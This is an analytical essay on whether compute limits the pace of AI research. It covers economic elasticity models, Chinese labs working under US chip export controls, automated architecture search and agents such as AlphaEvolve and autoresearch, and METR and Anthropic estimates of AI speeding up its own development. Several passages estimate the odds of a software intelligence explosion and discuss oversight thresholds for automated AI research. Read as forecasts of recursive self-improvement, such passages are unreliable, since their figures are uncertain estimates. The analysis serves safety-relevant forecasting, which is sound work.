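The values in the column for ten times the labor hardly change, even though the ceilings range from 2 to infinity. Experience with modest increases in labor is therefore very weak evidence of where the ceiling is. Cotra's guess that AI tools had multiplied researchers' work by ten and doubled the pace at Anthropic falls inside that column, but it is too uncertain to show which ceiling applies.

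### What ten times the compute would buy

With equal weights on labor and compute, the same table applies to compute. Ten times the compute with the same researchers would make progress 1.8 to 3.2 times faster. The gain from compute also has a ceiling. With *r* = −0.2, a company with unlimited chips and today's staff could progress at most 32 times faster, because it would run short of ideas worth testing. This ceiling is the design claim in economists' terms, and the ceiling on the gain from labor is the turnaround claim.

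Equal weights are only an assumption, and the choice of *a* considerably affects the ceiling, (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*), though Forethought treats it as a minor matter. If a company can buy any amount of labor and compute at market prices, its spending should reflect the weights, since it would otherwise shift money to the input that helped more. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million. Compute was about three quarters of the total, and its share would be higher if the staff figures left out people who do no research.

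A weight of 0.75 on compute lowers the ceiling for *r* = −0.2 from 32 to a little over 4, but it makes additional compute more valuable. Ten times as much compute would speed up progress about fivefold at that *r*, and between 3.1 and 5.6 times across the range of *r* in the table. These results are rough, because Chinese companies can't buy chips freely and the formula may describe research poorly. But under each of these assumptions, a tenfold increase in compute speeds up progress by clearly less than ten times.

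### Is the ceiling real?

The argument about the ceiling grew out of a debate over whether AI doing the research could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI methods faster and faster without more hardware. Skeptics reply that the need for experiments would hold it back. They argue that researchers could use their compute more carefully, but once they had, progress would slow again because good ideas get harder to find.

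To quantify this, Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital seems to be about 0.7. That corresponds to *r* = −0.4 and a ceiling below 6. Estimates of *r* for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

Forethought thinks these numbers are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, and the argument works only if they still hold when that ratio varies by a factor of thousands. They also tend to rise when economists look at longer periods, because firms reorganize to use whatever they have plenty of. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is why Cobb-Douglas describes long-run growth well. A lab full of very fast AI researchers might reorganize in days or weeks instead of decades.

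Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving them. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. If that is even roughly right, better staff alone would push the speedup past the ceiling for *r* = −0.4. Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but they show that people who do this work don't see compute as that tight a limit.

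Researchers could also get more out of each unit of compute by running smaller tests, designing them better, stopping bad ones early and making every program involved more efficient. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller test. Based on conversations with AI researchers about such methods, Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgment about what researchers far better than any alive could do, so a skeptic can reject it, and Forethought accepts that the case for a low ceiling is worth exploring.

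A stronger reason is that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on its existing chips. Skeptics answer that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, so they need more compute as those runs grow.

Forethought replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of experiments near the frontier must have fallen because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. But if much of that progress came from running the transformer at larger sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the rate of invention could have fallen without lowering measured progress.

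Forethought's last reason is that the formula treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link, but there might be several routes to better AI, and only one has to work. Researchers could write better software around an existing model, or use the model's own output to improve its training data. In principle, an unlimited number of workers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so a shortage of computing power can't impose an absolute limit. The weakness of this argument is that researchers don't know how far low-compute routes lead until they have tried them, and some attempts would need large machines.

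On balance, Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. It defines one as an improvement in methods, made in less than a year on existing hardware, that is equivalent to increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold. It expects the choice between *r* = −0.2 and *r* = 0 to matter little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table the difference appears earlier. With 1,000 times the labor, the pace is 10 at *r* = −0.2 and 32 at *r* = 0.

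### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from the cost of renting chips.

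Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. A company that can easily replace labor with compute should have taken advantage of this by using far more compute per employee. If it keeps its costs as low as possible, then

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where *σ* is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation and found *σ* = 2.58. With that value, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves. Labor and compute replace each other readily, and there is no ceiling.

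They then tried another model in which research needs experiments on the scale of the company's largest models. The input is no longer raw compute but the number of such experiments the company can afford:

*E* = *x* × (research compute / training compute)

The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is as good as a full one, *x* is 1,000. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments. The gap between the two results is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because it is much larger than the uncertainty around each.

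The two models reach different results because one uses the price of raw compute and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Raw compute was getting cheaper, and companies spend a larger share on something that gets cheaper only if they use it to replace other things. But frontier experiments were getting more expensive, because the largest AI models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If companies spend a growing share on something as its price rises, they presumably can't easily replace it.

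Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. The data for the raw-compute model are better, but adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the elasticity, which shouldn't have happened if that model were correct.

The biggest problem is that no yearly figures exist for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other R&D as on final training runs, but an error in the ratio hardly matters if it is the same for every company and year, because it only changes the equation's constant. A changing ratio would be far more serious. In the frontier model, a fixed ratio means that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year,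 so the input whose effect the model is supposed to measure never varies. The finding that labor can't replace experiments therefore has very little evidence behind it.

The elasticity also decides whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu write the improvement of methods as

rate of change of *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

where *A* is the quality of the methods, *F* is the combined effect of labor and compute, *θ* is a constant and *λ* is at most 1, to allow for people getting in each other's way. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder than the last. Better methods would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so *F* would grow along with *A*. With an elasticity above 1, progress explodes if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. With an elasticity below 1, *F* stops at its ceiling and *φ* alone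 has to exceed 1. They find that fairly implausible, since even a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes a problem that the economist Philip Trammell has raised with most such models. These models assume that a company can always divide research among more workers, so that doubling the number of workers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In practice, some ideas depend on earlier results, and neither extra researchers nor extra slow machines can shorten the wait for those results.

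### How much a small test can tell

The choice between the two models depends on whether a test of fixed size stays useful as the largest AI models grow. Suppose OpenAI had spent on experiments all of the $4.5 billion that didn't go to final training runs in 2024, and that training GPT-4.5 cost $400 million. It could have afforded about 11 experiments at full size, 1,100 at a hundredth of the size or 110,000 at a ten-thousandth. A company limited to 11 tests a year has to choose them carefully, and adding researchers would mostly produce ideas that nobody could try. With 110,000 tests, researchers would probably run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute.

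When the next model takes ten times the compute, the same budget allows only about one full-size test, but just as many tests at one ten-thousandth of GPT-4.5's compute. If these small tests still predict what will work in the larger model, raw compute is the right measure of how much the company can experiment, and researchers can make up for a lot of missing compute by choosing experiments better. If each test also has to grow tenfold, the company needs ten times the compute to keep testing at its old rate.

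Small tests of language models work for evaluating changes like SwiGLU and for predicting a model's loss, but they understate the transformer's advantage and barely revealed GPT-3's ability to learn from examples. AI research may therefore have no single elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Labor can replace compute quite well when researchers refine a known design, but much less well when they look for a method that only works on a large machine.

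A company that spends a bigger research budget on many small tests can search faster through familiar kinds of ideas. If it runs a few large tests instead, it learns about ideas that smaller rivals can't evaluate, but it waits longer for each result and has fewer chances to get lucky.

### Trials with random budgets

More data of the same kind would not help much, because companies with more compute also tend to attract better researchers, and comparing the companies can't separate the two effects. One proposal is to assign researchers compute budgets at random, so that the groups differ on average only in compute, and then count the useful improvements each group finds.

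The formula shows how hard it would be to learn the ceiling this way. Suppose one group gets its normal compute budget and another gets a tenth of it. With equal weights, the second group's output would be 24 percent of normal if the ceiling is 5.7, and 30 percent if it is 1,024. No realistic trial could tell these apart, since researchers can barely agree on how to count improvements. With a hundredth of the budget, the figures would be 4 and 8 percent. The relative difference is larger, but both are very small amounts of progress. A long trial with many researchers might detect the difference, and it would use little compute because the group with the smaller budget uses hardly any.

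A trial would also have to last long enough for people to adjust. Researchers who suddenly lose nine tenths of their chips will at first just run fewer of the tests they had already planned. After some months they may have found ways to learn more from the chips they have left. This kind of adjustment is why economists find higher elasticities over long periods.

Two other related proposals are to test directly how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and to separate the contribution of data from that of the rest of the design. Researchers have started on both, with Gundlach and colleagues' small scaling experiments and the September 2026 comparison of training methods and texts. In that comparison, better text saved more compute than better methods did, so the labor and compute used to choose and produce text are also part of the question, and the usual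 models don't represent them separately.

None of these experiments reached the scale of a leading company's models. Checking whether their results hold at that scale takes at least one full-size training run, which cost something like $400 million for GPT-4.5, so only a few companies could do it.

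## Chinese AI companies short of chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, where companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have skilled researchers and working designs. The restrictions are a little like an experiment that no AI company has run, in which researchers are assigned compute at random. If computing power sets the pace of discovery, the Chinese companies should find new designs more slowly than their American rivals. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies differ from American ones in more than their chips and have found ways around the restrictions.

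Chinese AI companies responded to the shortage partly by renting chips in data centers outside China. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for advanced US chips in overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The rule is too recent to explain much about the models these companies had released by early December.

### A $5.6 million training run

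The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek trained the language model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's staff, reports that these connections carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The US government blocked sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023, so DeepSeek probably bought its chips before then.

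Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The main stage lasted less than two months. According to the report, the cost figure excludes earlier research and ablations on the design, algorithms and data, though people often quote it as the cost of developing the model. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research and development compute as at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, the full cost would be between $25 million and $58 million.

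In one large excluded test, DeepSeek checked whether a model would learn as well if most of its arithmetic used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers need and in theory doubles the speed. It trained models of two sizes both ways, on about a trillion tokens per run. The larger model used about 21 billion weights for each token, so by the usual formula of 6 FLOP per weight and token, its two runs needed about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly 8 percent of V3's own training compute, or at least four days on the whole cluster, to test one change. The loss differed by less than 0.25 percent, and DeepSeek adopted the method.

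### Did scarcity prompt the design?

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all its weights for every token, takes 2,448 billion FLOP per token.

Another part of the design saves memory when the model is running. As a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it needn't calculate them again. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one much shorter list of numbers, *c*, for each token. The model calculates *c* from the token's full list *h*, and expands it into keys *k* and values *v* when it needs them:

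*c* = *Ah*,  *k* = *Bc*,  *v* = *Dc*

Here *A*, *B* and *D* are tables of weights that the model learns in training. A small additional key records the order of the words. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token this way, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

DeepSeek also had to limit traffic between chips. It spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and each token goes to eight experts, which could all be in different machines. Data travels at about 160 gigabytes per second within a machine but only 50 between machines. DeepSeek therefore sends each token to at most four machines. The token crosses the slow link once for each machine, and the fast links inside carry it to its experts.

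Even so, communication took about as long as calculation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting for data. DeepSeek wrote a schedule in which each chip calculates with one batch of tokens while it sends and receives another, which nearly doubles the speed. Communication used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

The export rules explain less of the design of these methods than they seem to. The H800 has as much memory as the H100, so the rules gave DeepSeek no special reason to compress keys and values. The rules slowed the links inside each machine but not the links between machines, which were already slower. On H100s the difference in speed would have been even greater, so the four-machine limit would have been at least as useful.

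A better example is tensor parallelism, a common method that splits a single multiplication among several chips, which must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek avoided it in training because it runs poorly on the H800's slower links. Here the rules changed how DeepSeek divided the work among its chips, but not what the network calculates.

A general shortage of compute probably mattered more than any particular restriction. Zhao and colleagues describe the huge clusters of Alibaba, Google, Meta and others as too expensive for smaller teams, and present careful design as a way for those teams to compete. But Google had plenty of chips when it developed mixture-of-experts transformers years earlier, and predicting several tokens ahead, which V3 also does, was an idea from Meta. Scarcity seems to have given DeepSeek a strong reason to adopt and refine such ideas. This fits the earlier evidence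 that labor can replace compute fairly well when researchers are improving a known design.

### Longer waits

Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited most of China's leading AI companies in spring 2026, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that "everyone is limited in progress" by a lack of Nvidia chips and would buy more if they could. People at the companies spoke well of Huawei's chips for running finished models but still regarded Nvidia's as the standard for training.

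These were mostly private conversations, so Lambert gives no figures for how long researchers wait. Another member of the group cautioned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were trying to make a good impression. A chip shortage wouldn't impress visitors, so the complaint is somewhat more believable, unless the hosts hoped it would help loosen the rules. The companies don't seem to reserve their chips for senior staff. According to Interconnected (2026), student interns get full access to compute to develop ideas and run experiments.

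Older chips can also slow individual tests, a problem that more of them can't fix. In reinforcement learning, a model writes each attempt at a problem one token at a time and can't learn from the attempt until it is finished. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the links between their machines limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each attempt. The limit would be about 1,200 with the much faster links in Nvidia's GB200 system, which belongs to the Blackwell generation that US rules are meant to keep out of China. At these theoretical speeds, an attempt of 10,000 tokens would take two and a half minutes on their machines and 8 seconds on the GB200. A laboratory with many older machines could run more attempts at once, but each attempt would take just as long.

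The most direct estimate of a delay comes from people familiar with Moonshot, who told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). These unnamed sources have an interest in how the public sees the rules, but their forecast is plausible. If computation takes up all six months, losing half its computing power would double Moonshot's interval. If computation takes up only three of the six months, those three would have to grow to nine to double the interval, which would mean losing two thirds of its computing power.

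The time between releases is also longer than a design cycle, since it includes the final training run. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot plans to make its next model, Kimi K4, significantly larger than Kimi K3, so some of the extra time might go into training it.

Z.ai faces a similar choice between size and speed. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, the better design made up for a roughly three- to fourfold difference in size.

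### How far behind Chinese models are

The simplest measure of the gap is how many months earlier an American model reached the same level.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023, on an index of many tests | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, in five fields | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

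The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is probably the best recent measure. CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a question of difficulty *δ* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

which has the same form as the Elo formula in chess. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models across different tests. It also chose its tests before seeing the scores, and kept some of them secret.

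That matters because V4 looked much better on tests that DeepSeek had selected, where it was about level with American models only two months older. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate programs into other languages, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern among models whose weights anyone can download, which include most of the leading Chinese models. These open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones.

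Until summer 2026 the gap appeared to be shrinking. The UK institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months was down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked third in the world. But K3 was much weaker at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

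In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between Chinese and American AI at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. By early December, however, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked only twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the firm had made its index harder in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) thinks the new tests revealed a gap that older ones had missed.

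If so, the fall from fourth to twelfth mostly corrects an earlier underestimate. American companies have also released stronger models since the summer, so the gap may have grown as well, but nobody has measured it in months using the same tests before and after those releases. The evidence supports a lag of roughly six to ten months, with no clear trend since 2023.

### Why a steady lag is hard to interpret

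Chinese companies have kept up this well with far less training compute, as Epoch AI's estimates show.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated (China) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

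Grok 3 used about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored 2 points higher, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, although Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If methods became three times as efficient each year, making up a factor of 16 would take two and a half years. But Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched o4-mini, an OpenAI model released less than seven months earlier.

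This could mean that compute matters less than the turnaround claim suggests, but a company that follows others also has much less searching to do. In the earlier example of 36 tests of 15 days each, the leader needs almost a year and a half. A follower who learns which idea worked can skip the other 35 tests. American companies publish less than they used to, but even a product can reveal that an approach works. Lambert describes Chinese laboratories as ideal "fast-followers", good at problems that others have already shown to be solvable. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they could have found the same designs on their own.

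Companies that are behind can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model when it trained V3. Distilling a rival's model gives a company some of the benefit of the rival's compute, much as Stockfish's small network learned from positions that Leela Chess Zero had scored. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Moonshot's K3 did well in general but poorly at hacking. After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot, it reportedly began to use models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

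Chinese AI companies have bought chips early and rented them abroad, and some may also have obtained banned ones. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop K3. If the allegations are true, Moonshot was less short of chips than one would expect from the export rules.

Other differences would slow Chinese companies even if they had unlimited chips. Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute in 2025. Lambert also found that training data from Chinese suppliers was often poor, so researchers spent much of their time building practice problems for reinforcement learning themselves. American companies can pay suppliers more than $10 million for a single set of these problems.

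American companies cracked down on distillation just as Washington tightened the rules on overseas chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. If Chinese models fall further behind in the autumn of 2026, it will be especially hard for outsiders to tell how much of the delay came from slower experiments and how much from losing access to answers from other companies' models.

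### When success can't buy machines

The design claim assumes that a company with a working design can raise money and use it to build bigger machines. Moonshot could raise money more easily than it could build the machines. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that within days of K3's release, demand was so high that the company ran short of compute and stopped accepting new subscriptions. By the end of July, it was reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips despite the export controls.

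This is consistent with the claim that success attracts money, but it shows that the money helps only if somebody is able and allowed to sell the machines. Success can even reduce the compute available for research for a while, because researchers can't run experiments on chips that are serving customers. OpenAI avoided that problem because it could add chips fast enough for both customers and research.

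Chinese companies could still use the money to get more machines, but more slowly. Many of the laboratories Lambert visited already had Huawei chips, and each Huawei chip that runs a finished model for customers frees an Nvidia chip for experiments.

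## AI systems that run the experiments themselves

In the cases so far, people chose the designs and machines only tested them. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had a program choose the designs too. If this works in general, a company could get new designs with compute alone.

### 12,800 networks on 800 chips

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a small neural network, called the controller, that designs other networks. For each layer, the controller picks the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 points), their number (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it. A graphics chip then trains the proposed network on 45,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and measures its accuracy on another 5,000.

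The controller learns from the results. Its reward *R* is the accuracy cubed, which exaggerates differences between good networks: a rise from 94 to 95 percent adds 2.7 points to the reward. Each of the controller's weights *θ* then changes according to

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* × (*R* − *b*) × ∂ln *P*/∂*θ*

where *P* is the probability the controller gave to the network it proposed, *b* is a running average of recent rewards and *η* sets the size of the step. If a network beats the recent average, the controller becomes more likely to propose similar ones.

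The program trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. The best had an error rate of 4.47 percent, which Zoph and Le reduced to 3.65 percent by adding 40 detectors to every layer. A comparable network designed by people had an error rate of 3.74 percent, or 3.46 percent with an extra technique that Zoph and Le didn't use. So the program matched good human designers, with some human help at the end.

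The search took 28 days according to a later Google paper, or two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). Since each chip trained about 16 networks in turn, one test took roughly 21 to 42 hours. A single chip would have needed 30 to 60 years to run the whole search. Using 800 chips allowed more tests per round but did not shorten the rounds, so the controller could learn from only about 16 successive rounds of results.

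### When random choice does nearly as well

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched for one small building block on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, because searching directly on ImageNet's larger pictures would have taken far more computing. The search ran for four days on 500 chips. They then stacked copies of the block to make a larger network for ImageNet. Its first guess was right 82.7 percent of the time, 1.2 points better than the best published human design, and it needed 28 percent less calculation.

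The same team tried choosing building blocks at random. The controller's best network was still more than a percentage point better, but the gap had shrunk since 2016. Zoph and colleagues suggested that they had set up the choices so well that even random ones often gave good networks.

Li and Talwalkar made a stronger comparison in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They picked networks at random, stopped training the weak ones early and reached an error rate of 2.85 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with the 2.89 percent reported for ENAS, a leading search method with a trained controller. The best method at the time still did somewhat better. The result also doesn't apply directly to the 2016 search, because Li and Talwalkar used a later set of choices, and in Zoph and Le's own comparison on a language task the controller clearly beat random search.

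*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) suggests that training the ENAS controller added little because its internal state held no meaningful information about the networks it proposed. ENAS also saved compute by making all candidates share one set of weights, which may have caused the search to miss designs that needed very different weights.

In Zoph and Le's language experiment, a controller program picked among some 6 × 10¹⁶ versions of a recurrent network's repeating unit. Most of the design work had gone into deciding what the program could choose from. The winning version improved Google's English-to-German translation by 0.5 points. A few months later, another group at Google dropped recurrence and built the transformer, which gained more than 2 points over the best earlier result. Zoph and Le's program could never have found the transformer, however many chips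 it had, because the design wasn't among its options.

### Programs that rewrite programs

A language model can propose any change that can be written as code, so people no longer need to list the options. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of scored programs and shows some of the best to a language model, which suggests edits. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the edited programs and adds the good ones to the collection. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions where an earlier system needed millions, and it can spend hours testing each one.

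AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up a large multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models so that it ran 23 percent faster on average on Google's chips. This cut training time by 1 percent, so by Amdahl's law, the multiplication must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. On a run costing $400 million, roughly what GPT-4.5 cost, saving 1 percent is worth $4 million. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers about 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide.

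These gains held at full scale because the trials measured what Google wanted to improve. A calculation that runs faster on a chip will also run faster during training. A change to what a network learns is harder to judge, since a small model may respond differently from a large one.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, tests changes of that kind. It builds on a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an AI agent one record-holding program and asks it to match the next record. Without hints, the best agents, which used models from early 2025, recovered less than a fifth of the speed-up people had achieved. They recovered less than half even with detailed hints describing the changes,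 so implementing known improvements was also hard for them.

The contest had already shown that a trial lasting minutes can produce a method useful for training a very large model. One record came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights. Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, but first had to modify it to keep long runs stable.

By March 2026 agents could find improvements themselves. Andrej Karpathy, who had earlier rebuilt the 1989 digit reader, published a program called autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. That allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 overnight. Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Those changes also worked on a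 model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

| Search | Task | One trial | Trials | Gain | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller, 2016 | Design a network for tiny pictures | 21 to 42 hours | 12,800 | Error of 3.65%, against 3.74% | The unit found in the language search helped in translation |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Speed up one calculation in Gemini's training | Up to hours | Thousands in general | 1% less training time | Yes, measured in real training |
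| Speedrunning benchmark, 2025 | Repeat known speed-ups | About 3 to 45 minutes | Repeated attempts at 19 tasks | Less than a fifth of the human gain without hints | Not tested |
| Autoresearch, 2026 | Improve a small model's training | 5 minutes | About 700 | 11% less training time | Yes, to twice as many layers |

Karpathy's result fits the turnaround claim well, since hardly anyone would try 700 changes by hand to find 20 worth about half a percent each. Most of the successful changes adjusted settings or corrected oversights in a program that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. They are more like Fishtest's two-point improvements in chess than like the invention of the transformer. Doubling the number of layers also still leaves the model far from a leading company's model.

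### How much research AI does in 2026

Models have since become much better at long tasks. In March 2025, the best ones succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This length doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, the kind of work that autoresearch does, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

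AI systems do worse when success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is somewhat like both tasks, because nobody can check the choice until much later.

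The companies report large effects on their own work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. The 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. In a survey, staff estimated that this model made them about four times as productive.

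None of these figures measures how fast research advances. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and question framing, and said people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Code now takes less effort to produce, so people write more of it for less important purposes. In a discussion of the eightfold figure by Kwa and others, one participant describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Someone in the same discussion points out that if coding had taken half of researchers' time and every line needed a fixed amount of other work, cutting coding time to zero could at most have doubled the output of code. An eightfold rise means that AI also sped up the other work, or that much of the extra code needed less of it.

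METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and studied how quickly its models' scores had risen on an index of many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

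Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put the figure just below 2 in the private version of the report and called it plausible that the true value was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

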